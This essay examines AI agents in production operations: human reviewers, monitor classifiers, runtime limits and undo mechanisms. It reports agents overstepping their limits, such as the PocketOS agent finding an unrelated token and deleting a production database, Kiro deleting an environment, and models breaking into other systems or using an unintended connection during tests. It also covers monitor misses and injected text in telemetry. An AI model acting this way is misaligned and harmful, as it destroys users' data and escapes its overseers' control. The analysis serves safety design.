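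The number of incidents also depends partly on how many changes a company chooses to ship. Tane complains that incident response limits how fast teams can ship software, but a team that ships more changes than it can supervise could also ship fewer. Watching for weaker signs also creates work. If an operator runs 10,000 extra checks a day and 1% raise a false alarm, that makes 100 false alarms a day. If an agent responds to one in 50 of them with a needless change, production gets two needless changes a day.

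### Reviewers who approve almost everything

The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the actions it asks permission for, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. In auto mode, a separate model, called a classifier, judges each action in place of the user and blocks the risky ones.

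Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

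Using both the testers and the classifier would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

These testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose. An engineer responsible for a payment service would probably read a request more carefully, although perhaps not at 3 am while handling a dozen alarms. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

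Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of proposals when the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, which weakens the case against reviewers. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are clearly reading it. The habit of approving everything may therefore come largely from being asked to approve too many small steps. An engineer who has to approve 50 commands during an incident will stop reading them, but may well think about a single request to roll back the payment release that also lists the other changes the rollback would remove.

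Even a good summary can mislead a reviewer because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that this bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. If an agent wrongly blames the payment incident on a surge in demand and attaches a graph of rising traffic, the reviewer is likely to check traffic rather than memory use.

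Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) is not consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice when it made the mode the default in August 2026.

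The evidence supports removing repetitive approvals that people no longer read. The evidence for removing human review of a single, well-explained decision about production systems is much weaker, because none of these tests measured that kind of decision.

### Three cases of harm

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess capacity on its backbone, the network between its data centres, cut every backbone connection. The company's tool for auditing such commands failed to stop this one because of a bug.

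Another automatic mechanism then made the failure worse. Facebook's DNS servers still worked, but when they could no longer reach the data centres, they withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to find them. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) notes that the outage also affected the internal tools that engineers use every day. Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, but Facebook would not add to its published account, and the exact command and bug remain unknown. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows what can happen when a company relies on software to review dangerous commands.

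The second case is a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. According to Reuters' summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, the engineers normally needed a second person's approval but had not sought it.

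Amazon rejects this explanation and blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which implies that they were involved.

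Amazon denied having an AI problem, but it has since added human review by making peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two. Amazon first said that the user was at fault "in both instances", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements could both be true if the second event affected another part of the company, but Amazon did not say so in its statement.

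The third case began on a Friday afternoon in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by Crane, the company's founder. Crane had given it a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't work, the agent decided to delete a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete production data. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups stored on the same volume were gone. The most recent other backup was three months old, and when customers arrived the next morning to collect their cars, the rental firms had no record of the bookings.

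PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, confirms most of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the entire account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its website did not make clear which one to choose. The website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that users could undo it, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since recovered all the data, so early reports of lasting gaps, such as The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation*, are out of date.

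When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A language model's explanation after the event is not a record of how it reached the decision, though many readers took this one as a confession. The token and the deletion command are better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

### "User error" or "AI error"

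One way to test these labels is to ask what change would have prevented the harm. The table lists the answer for each case, using the Financial Times' account of Cost Explorer. Facebook's column is partly a guess because the company has disclosed so little.

| What could have been different | Facebook | Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of action | A command that affects only part of the backbone | Kiro makes a smaller change | The agent reports the faulty credential and stops |
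| Permissions | No single command can reach every router | The engineer's role cannot delete the environment | The token can only manage web addresses |
| Approval | The audit tool works | A second engineer refuses the deletion | A person sees that the volume holds production data |
| Recovery | Repair tools do not depend on the backbone | Not known | The deletion waits 48 hours |

Any one of the changes in the first three rows would probably have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. The choice, the permissions and the missing or faulty check were therefore all causes, and "user error" and "AI error" are not mutually exclusive explanations. Approval is the least certain of the three to have helped, because a reviewer might have agreed to the deletion without reading the request.

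Amazon is right that a narrower role would have stopped Kiro, but permissions determine only what people and tools can do, not how likely they are to do it. An engineer may hold an overly broad role for years without deleting anything, and a script deletes only what its author wrote it to delete. Amazon's comparison with other tools would show that AI was irrelevant only if those tools, given the same role, were just as likely to delete the environment. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates.

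The label affects what people fix. A company that blames the user may correct one role and leave the agent just as likely to delete things, while one that blames the AI may wait for a better model and leave a powerful token in a forgotten file. The root cause also depends on who is looking for it. Crane could have removed the token, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and the agent's developers could have made it less likely to look for other credentials. Anthropic had also seen an agent do this internally after an authentication error.

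### Whether machines' mistakes are worse

Supporters of autonomy often say that people cause most outages. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed to their significant outages, though only about 31% called it a major contributor. The most common error, cited by 59%, was staff not following procedures. Software that carries out the same steps every time should make this error less often.

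But the survey does not compare people with agents. It counts the outages that people helped to cause but not those they prevented, and it gives no error rate per action for people or agents. Donnellan and colleagues treat human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, partly because it is hard to separate from other faults. For example, a bad update may combine a software defect, a mistaken change and a failed test. Uptime Institute (2026), which published the survey, also warns that more automation can cause different kinds of problems.

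One such problem is a mistake that identical agents repeat everywhere. Suppose a company has 1,000 clusters of servers, can lose 100 of them without customers noticing, and gets the same unusual alarm in all of them. If a separate engineer handles each cluster, and each independently has a 5% chance of making a harmful mistake, the company loses about 50 clusters, and the chance of losing more than 100 is negligible. If copies of one agent handle all the clusters, and there is a 1% chance that the agent misreads this kind of alarm, the company has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 1,000. Its average loss is only ten clusters, a fifth as many as with the engineers, but it is much more likely to lose more than 100.

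The example simplifies both people and agents. Engineers who follow the same runbook can all make the same mistake, and copies of an agent do not always agree. Lu and colleagues found that one agent gave different answers to the same incidents. The danger also exists without AI. In the Facebook outage, one command cut off every data centre. Even so, an agent that makes errors less often than people can cause a worse disaster. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who want agents to have more authority, accept that an agent's mistakes can spread further and faster than a person's.

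Agents can also go beyond their assigned task in ways that few engineers would. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases from July and August 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Another model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, used an unintended internet connection to search for answers instead of solving the problem it had been given.

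Most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they do not show how often an agent repairing a server would do the same. But similar behaviour has occurred in ordinary work. At Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods (units in which clusters run software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic says the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent given a narrow task will stay within it.

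### Agents as first responders

Tane wants agents to receive every alert first and to call an engineer only when they meet something new. Anthropic already works this way with failures in its software build and test systems. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes hearing at 10 pm that about 44 tests had stopped running. He asked the agent, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. Test systems are a favourable setting for this approach because a mistake in one rarely harms customers directly.

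Tane's proposal also keeps more human review than its title suggests. He says the only valid result of an investigation is a "diff", a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although his diagram also includes automatic fixes. Engineers would no longer handle the first response, but they would still approve most changes. But if agents propose dozens of changes a day, engineers may start accepting them as automatically as Claude Code's users do.

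In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies that an agent on call is a form of control automation, like an aircraft's autopilot. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but this complexity also makes its behaviour harder to understand when something goes wrong. He expects agents to resolve many incidents successfully, but worries about a complex incident in which the agent tries to help, makes matters worse and keeps trying. By the time an engineer steps in, the original fault is entangled with the agent's changes, and the engineer may also have to counter what the agent is still doing.

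Parts of Hochstein's prediction have already happened with simpler automation. During the October 2025 AWS outage, engineers had to switch off an automatic failover that kept removing healthy capacity. In SRE-Marathon, one agent aimed nearly all of its actions at faults it never repaired.

The disagreement is about whether an agent can recognise a problem it can't handle. Tane's plan depends on this because the agent decides when to call for help. When the PocketOS agent's credential failed, it had an obvious reason to stop, but it looked for another credential instead. An operator can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by alerting an engineer as soon as the agent starts to make changes in a serious incident. If the repair failed, the engineer would already have been following events for several minutes.

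That engineer still has to know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate. People who mostly monitor a machine get worse, through lack of practice, at the job they may suddenly have to take over, and they take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators practise so little.

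Papapanagiotou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents work. This is reasonable for repairs that an agent does reliably and that nobody will need to do by hand again. But Google's own agent hands an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause, so people still need to know how to investigate. Operators could maintain that skill by having engineers handle some ordinary incidents without the agent, though outages would then last somewhat longer.

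### Which actions can go ahead without approval

Whether approval is worthwhile depends on the action. Let w be the number of minutes spent waiting for approval, and h the harm that the outage does per minute. Let e be the probability that the agent's proposed action is wrong, c the probability that a reviewer would notice, and D the damage the wrong action would do. Skipping approval is then better when

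w × h > e × c × D

In the daytime payment example, approval takes six minutes, so a shop losing 100 orders a minute loses 600 while it waits. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and a careful reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes, approval is worth the wait only if a wrong action would lose more than 600 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 15,000 orders. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the figure is about 88,000. A mistaken rollback that engineers reverse within ten minutes might lose 1,000 orders, so the agent should act without approval in either case. Deleting the order database could lose every order on record, so waiting is justified even if the reviewer is fairly careless.

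The calculation leaves out the practice that engineers gain from reviewing repairs, and any legal duty of human oversight still applies. Its least reliable input is e, especially for drastic actions, because agents have taken few of them under observation.

An agent can read telemetry without approval if it uses only the credentials it was given. Small, easily reversed repairs, such as restarting one copy of a service or moving work off a suspect server, can go ahead under advance approval for the whole category, but the agent should first have a good record with that particular repair. A rollback qualifies only if nobody has shipped other changes since the release.

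Changes to an entire region or fleet are harder to decide, because a long wait does great harm when millions of customers are affected, and so does a mistake that reaches every server. The agent can often try the change on a small part of the system while an engineer logs in. The engineer can then judge the result as well as the agent's argument for the change. If even that would take too long, the operator needs a fixed response that engineers have already tested.

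Removing human review is not justified for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or destroying backups. These actions are seldom urgent, and the harm from one mistake can outweigh the benefit of years of faster repairs. Crane argues that they should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and the PocketOS case supports him. An operator can also make some of these actions reversible. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so if an agent deletes the wrong volume, the customer suffers an interruption but has two days to recover the data.

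## Limits enforced while the system runs

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works no matter how badly an agent has reasoned. Operators can build other limits that don't depend on the agent's reasoning by placing a separate program between the agent and the infrastructure. The program checks each proposed action and can refuse it. It can be much simpler than the agent because it does not have to diagnose incidents or choose remedies.

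### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The idea comes from control engineering, where it is called the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a better production process because the last attempt to modify the control software had stopped the plant. Running several copies of the software and taking the majority's output would not have helped, because upgrading a minority of the copies would have no effect, and a bug in an upgraded majority would bring the system down. Simplex was designed to let engineers try new software in a working plant even if that software contained errors.

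*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast program first, while a small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The small program then checks that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and checking a list takes far less work than sorting it.

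With a physical machine, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the machine unstable and allow the rest. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the backup can handle.

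*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this range more exactly. A state is admissible if it meets every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup controller could take over from there and keep the system safe. A car heading for a wall at 100 kilometres an hour from ten metres away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one. The backup therefore has to take over while the state is still recoverable, leaving a margin for how far the system could move before the next check. Similarly, the service in the retry example looked healthy at 800 requests a second but could not recover from a three-second stoppage.

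*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) divides such a design into a primary controller, a monitor that checks for approaching violations, a safety controller, and logic that decides which controller's output to use. The safety controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, it performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

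The drawback is that the system may refuse safe commands. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that how freely the complex controller can act depends on how closely engineers can map the region in which the backup is certified to work. If engineers can certify only half of the truly safe region, the complex controller has to stay out of the other half.

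Clouds and networks fit this design only partly, because they seldom have a verified backup controller that could take over in any outage. A gateway can block a dangerous repair, but the outage continues, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens next, such as calling an engineer or running a fixed response. Sha also requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or stop it from running correctly and on time. An operational agent must therefore be unable to edit the gateway's rules, and the gateway must keep working during an outage. The simple component can also have bugs of its own, like the one in Facebook's audit tool that let through the command that cut the company's backbone.

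### One drain through Google's gateway

Suppose a service runs at four sites and one of them starts returning errors. An agent proposes to drain that site, which means sending its traffic to the other three. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the checks Google applies to such a change. Most run in a gateway called Actus. A drain would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent identifies itself with its own account, not that of the engineer who built it. It gets only the permissions it needs, when it needs them, and a permanent record links each action to that account.
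2. It picks "drain traffic" from a list of approved tools and sends a request. The gateway fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan. The agent cannot run a script on the load balancers directly.
3. The gateway performs a dry run, which predicts what would change and whom it would affect without changing anything.
4. It checks that the drain is aimed at an open incident. An agent that has wandered from its task would fail here.
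5. It checks that the other sites have enough spare capacity, and that the drain would not exceed a global rate limit.
6. It checks for other actions in progress that might clash with this one.
7. It scores the risk. Google's risk assessments consider ongoing software releases, other incidents, the time of day and how much of the service's error budget is left.
8. If the score is too high or production looks abnormal, the gateway withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer to approve the drain.
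9. After the drain starts, the gateway keeps polling the infrastructure to find out whether it succeeded.
10. At any point, engineers can press a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' actions in progress, blocks new ones, or revokes permission to act alone everywhere.

The capacity check shows why the same action can be safe in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon. If n equal sites each run at a load u, and the operator drains k of them, the load on each remaining site is

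u × n / (n − k)

| Load at each of four sites | After draining one | After draining two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% | 120% |
| 80% | 107% | 160% |

If one of the four sites is drained at 50% load, the remaining three have plenty of room for its traffic. At 80% load, they receive 7% more work than they can handle, and clients' retries may add more. The drain would then harm users of all four sites, including those it was meant to help.

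The formula assumes that the traffic spreads evenly. If all of it goes to the nearest site instead, that site reaches 100% even when the starting load is only 50%, so the check has to use the routes the traffic would really take. The gateway should also use the highest load forecast before the drained site returns. A drain that passes the check at 8 am, when load is 60%, overloads the other sites if demand reaches 80% by noon and the site is still drained.

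The last column shows why the gateway must check for other actions. If two agents ask at the same moment to drain different sites when each site is at 50% load, either drain alone would raise the remaining sites to a safe 67%, but both together would leave the two remaining sites with no spare capacity. The gateway therefore has to count the first drain's traffic as moved from the moment it approves that drain. Otherwise the second check may be out of date, as the Enactor's check was in the DynamoDB outage.

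None of these checks establishes that a drain is the right remedy. If the fault is in a database that all four sites share, draining one site does no harm but does not fix the problem. Google has not published how it calculates the risk score or how often the gateway refuses an action, so outsiders cannot judge whether the gateway is too strict or too lenient. Text inside telemetry, such as a log message or a support ticket, can mislead an agent, so the agent and the gateway must treat it as untrusted data and never as instructions.

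### What an operator can take back

An action's risk depends partly on whether it can be undone. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which proposes a small, trusted program for carrying out repairs, classifies actions on this basis. Some of the examples in the table come from that paper.

| Type of action | Meaning | Example | What may remain after undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse that software can apply automatically | Adding three copies of a service, then removing three | Errors that users saw in between |
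| Compensable | Needs a second action, designed in advance, to make up for it | Draining a site, then restoring its traffic | Empty caches at the returning site |
| Irreversible | No later action can restore what was there | Deleting the only copy of a database | Everything that was lost |

The program in *Rebooting Microreboot* accepts a plan to drain traffic only if the plan also includes the step that restores it. The program blocks irreversible actions unless an engineer authorises them separately. *Rebooting Microreboot* also warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Cutting a service from ten copies to one is easy to reverse, but customers may get errors until the other nine are back.

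Some changes are more destructive than they look. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, asked four agents to switch an Azure virtual machine from the "standard" type to the cheaper "spot" type, which Azure can reclaim at short notice. The switch requires destroying the machine and creating a new one from a saved image, even though it sounds like editing a setting. Three of the agents failed while trying to save the image. The agents ran on models that are now old, but the risk remains, and a dry run should reveal the deletion before it happens.

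Few products give agents a proper way to compensate for their actions. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 harnesses and runtimes, the software that runs an agent and connects it to tools. None offered inverse actions or planned compensation for changes an agent had made in outside systems. Almost all relied on human approval and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. Those that could restore anything mostly restored local files and saved states. Research has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, found that more of the literature covers accumulating and retrieving that information than recovering from mistakes in it.

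### Transactional No-Regression

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to make a repair system undo its own changes reliably enough to support a guarantee. STRATUS has one agent each for detecting failures, diagnosing them, repairing them and undoing changes. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

The guarantee rests on a severity score for each state s of the system:

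μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violations of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w are positive numbers that the operator chooses, and a complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS groups the repair agent's commands into transactions. For each transaction, it records the state, runs the commands, and checks whether the severity has increased. If it has, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Otherwise, STRATUS keeps the changes.

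Chen and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Single writer: at most one agent at a time can change the system, and it has exclusive access while it does so.
- Faithful undo: undoing a transaction restores the recorded state exactly.
- Bounded risk: a transaction contains at most K commands. They set K to 20.

Transactional No-Regression is then the claim that every externally visible state s satisfies

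μ(s) ≤ μ(s₀)

where s₀ is the state in which STRATUS first detected the failure. A state is externally visible if it is s₀ itself, follows a read-only step, or follows a completed transaction, whether STRATUS kept the changes or undid them.

The proof goes step by step from the first visible state, s₀. A read-only step changes nothing. STRATUS keeps a transaction only if severity is no higher at the end than at the start, and undoing a transaction restores the starting state exactly because undo is faithful. The single-writer rule prevents other agents from changing the system during a transaction. Severity in the visible states therefore never rises above its value in s₀. The proof does not need the limit of K commands, which restricts how long and complicated a single attempt can become.

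Chen and colleagues give the example of replacing a faulty version of a service. The agent stops all the copies, installs a patch and restarts three copies. Severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. With a bad patch, severity goes from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and STRATUS returns it to 15.

The values 22, 24 and 30 do not count as visible, because they occur inside a transaction where no other agent observes them. Customers are still affected, because nobody can use the service while the copies are stopped. The guarantee also sets no limit on how much worse the system may get before the changes are undone. Chen and colleagues write that the agent "keeps improving the system", but they prove only that it does not leave the system worse.

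The guarantee also depends on what the severity score includes. If each alert counts 1 and each violation of a service agreement counts 2, a change that clears three alerts and causes one violation lowers the score from 3 to 2. Switching off an alarm also lowers the score. Corrupted data that triggers no alert does not affect it.

### Where the assumptions fail

Undo cannot fully restore a system's earlier state when an action has destroyed information. STRATUS therefore rejects deletions or replaces them with recoverable actions, such as moving a file to a backup volume. But its rules may not catch every destructive command, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database showed that there may be little warning before one runs.

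An undo also cannot reverse effects outside the system. Suppose an agent's change makes a shop email 10,000 customers that their orders have been cancelled. The undo agent can restore the shop's settings, but it cannot unsend the emails, and some customers will already have bought elsewhere. Someone has to write a correction, which is a form of compensation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains a practical challenge for such effects.

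An undo also needs a working control plane. The proof assumes that STRATUS can restore the earlier state even after a complete crash, but in the Facebook outage the engineers' tools failed along with the network.

Two agents writing at once can break the guarantee even if each works correctly. Suppose one agent records that a service has ten copies and starts a repair. A second agent detects rising load and adds four copies. The first agent's repair fails, and undoing it restores the count to ten, which removes the extra four while customers need them. STRATUS prevents this between its own agents with a lock, but the lock does not stop an autoscaler, an engineer or another company's agent. The failure can also worsen during a read-only step, as in the payment incident, where memory would keep filling while the agent read the logs. The guarantee is therefore best understood as a limit on the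 harm STRATUS adds when nothing else is changing the system.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, demonstrated such conflicts with teams of coding agents. In one task, each agent was to update a different part of a program, but two edited the same test file, and one overwrote the other's work without any error message. Another agent relied on code that had just been removed by a different agent. Running the agents in parallel took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but the result was incorrect. The researchers then gave the failed plan to a planning model, which identified dependencies the plan had missed and wrote a new one that ran the conflicting steps in order. The new plan produced a correct result and was still 1.23 times as fast as running every step in sequence. The researchers conclude that guarantees against such conflicts must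 come from an ordinary deterministic program, since a better model would not have prevented agents from overwriting each other's work.

A limit of 20 commands does not bound the risk, because the number of commands is a poor measure of harm. Facebook disconnected all its data centres with one command. An operator also needs limits on how many machines or users a command can affect and how long it can run.

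### What undoing adds to repair

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks, 13 from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved nine of the AIOpsLab problems (69.2%) and nine of the ITBench problems (50%). The best competing agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks, because in eight problems STRATUS benefited from a flaw in the test. The injected faults disappeared when the affected programs restarted, whereas a wrong setting or a defective disk would persist.

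The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab test.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed attempt and tries again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Tries again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Makes one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the effects of the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but solving nine instead of three is a large enough difference to give operators a reason besides safety to want undo. The method was slow, however, with STRATUS retrying at least once on over 80% of the problems and at least five times on over 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt might affect customers.

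### When the confirmation goes missing

Undo and retry both depend on the agent knowing what it has done. Suppose it tells a cloud to add four servers. The cloud adds them, but the network drops the reply, so the agent sees an error. If it tries again, the operator gets eight servers instead of four.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this problem in sandboxed versions of payment, cloud, database and other business systems. They ran each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation, keeping all other conditions the same. Two small language models completed 83.54% of the normal runs, but recovered correctly from the lost confirmation in only 46.72% of the tasks they could complete normally. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect, such as a second payment, in 53.33% of trials.

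Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They completed 79.20% of the normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered in 21.48% of the tasks they could otherwise do, so success on normal runs was a poor guide to recovery.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table gives the two commercial models' recovery rates on four tasks for which the researchers could test faults at all three moments.

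| Moment of the fault | Try again | Check what happened, then try again if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77.17% | 76.92% |
| Partway through | 0% | 25.89% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.13% | 75.00% |

If nothing has happened yet, trying again is safe and checking first adds little, but checking makes a large difference after a completed change. A half-finished change is the hardest case. When the agent was deploying a new version of a cloud service, it could see that the version already existed, skip that step and switch the traffic over. In the other three tasks, it could not see the partial result or had no permitted way to repair it. For example, an interrupted update to a code repository left a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

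The most effective remedy was a unique key that the agent attached to each request, which let the server ignore any request it had already processed without involving the agent's reasoning. This made requests idempotent, meaning that repeating them had no further effect. When only a few of the servers recognised the keys, the commercial models recovered in 33.20% of the tasks they could do normally. Recovery rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates, when the researchers made every server recognise them. Operators can get a similar benefit by phrasing requests as targets, such as "set the number of servers to 14", because repeating "add four servers" would add four more each time.

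UndoBench's main comparison uses just 12 tasks, with one fault per run. Its experiments did not include a fault during the undo itself, which could leave a STRATUS-like system between two states. *Atomix* (2026) supports the finding about timing. It describes software that retries failed calls, removes duplicates and compensates for reversible effects. The software helped most when a call had taken effect but the reply was lost. Across a broader set of faults, it did about as well as a simpler method that returned to a checkpoint and replayed the work, though with only 30 tasks per setting.

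### Proving that a network change is safe

A gateway's capacity check only estimates what will happen, but for some network properties, software can prove that a change breaks no rule, whatever packets arrive.

Formal verification treats all the packets that a router handles in the same way as one set, and follows that set through the network. Testing every possible packet separately would be infeasible. Routers commonly decide what to do with a packet from its source and destination addresses, port numbers and protocol, which take up 104 bits in IPv4 and allow about 2 × 10³¹ combinations.

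Suppose a company's rule is that no packet from the guest wireless network may reach the payment database. Guest traffic normally goes through router A, which has a filter that drops such packets. Router A becomes congested, and an agent proposes to send guest traffic through router B. The check has three steps:

1. The verifier reads the proposed configuration of every router and works out where each would forward which packets.
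2. It starts with the set of all packets that a guest could send and follows them along every path, removing those that a filter drops.
3. It looks at what arrives at the database. If the set is empty, the rule holds for every possible packet. If not, the verifier reports an example.

In this case, router B has no filter, so the verifier would report a guest packet that gets through. The agent could then add the filter to B and repeat the check, and the gateway would apply the change only if the check passed.

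The order of the steps also matters, because routers do not all change at the same instant. If guest traffic moves to B a second before the filter is in place, the database is exposed for that second, even though both the old and the new configuration obey the rule. The verifier therefore has to check the intermediate states, or the gateway has to install the filter and confirm that it works before the traffic moves.

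The same method can prove that no packet travels in a loop, that two customers' networks stay separate, or that a site remains reachable if any single link fails. It is suited to checking repairs from the language models that fixed one network fault while breaking something else, because the verifier could reject any repair that broke a stated rule, regardless of the model's reasons for proposing it.

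The proof covers only where packets can go. Moving guest traffic to router B may satisfy every rule and still overload B, so the operator also needs a capacity check. The proof also applies to a model of the routers, so if a software bug makes a real router ignore a filter, the network will leak packets that the model drops. The model also goes out of date if a neighbouring company announces new routes after the check.

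A wrong specification is harder to notice, because the verifier can still prove that the network meets it. If a rule lists the payment database's old address, the proof succeeds but the database is unprotected. A missing rule has the same effect. A network that drops every packet satisfies "no guest may reach the database", so operators also need rules about what must get through. A rule that every data centre must stay connected to the backbone would have blocked Facebook's command, provided that the verifier worked and the command had to pass through it.

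### Small steps and speed limits

Since no check catches everything, operators also limit the blast radius, which is the set of services and users that an action could harm if it is wrong. The usual method is a staged rollout. Suppose an agent wants to change a setting in 1,000 clusters of servers. The gateway lets it change ten, waits 30 minutes, allows another 90, waits again, and then allows the remaining 900. If the change causes visible harm within the first 30 minutes, it affects only ten clusters. This addresses the danger of identical agents all making the same mistake.

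Each wait must be long enough for a fault to appear. In the payment incident, memory took time to fill. If the cache needed three hours to cause trouble, the faulty release would pass both half-hour waits and reach all 1,000 clusters after one hour. Longer waits catch more faults but delay good repairs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fixed waiting times to become a bottleneck as AI tools produce more code, and want automatic checks of each stage to determine when the next one starts. Such checks could detect the payment fault early if they measured the growth in memory use, but not if they measured only errors.

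Google also recommends feature flags, which are switches that turn off one part of a program while it runs. A flag for the new cache would have let an agent disable it without rolling back the release, which would also have removed other teams' changes. But engineers have to build the flag in beforehand and test the program with the flag switched off.

Rate limits control how quickly an agent can act. They can keep an agent stuck in a loop from restarting the same service hundreds of times. A limit on each agent is not enough, because 20 agents that may each restart one server a minute can together restart 20 a minute. The operator also needs a limit on the shared resource, such as allowing no more than 5% of a service's copies to restart at once, regardless of who requested the restarts.

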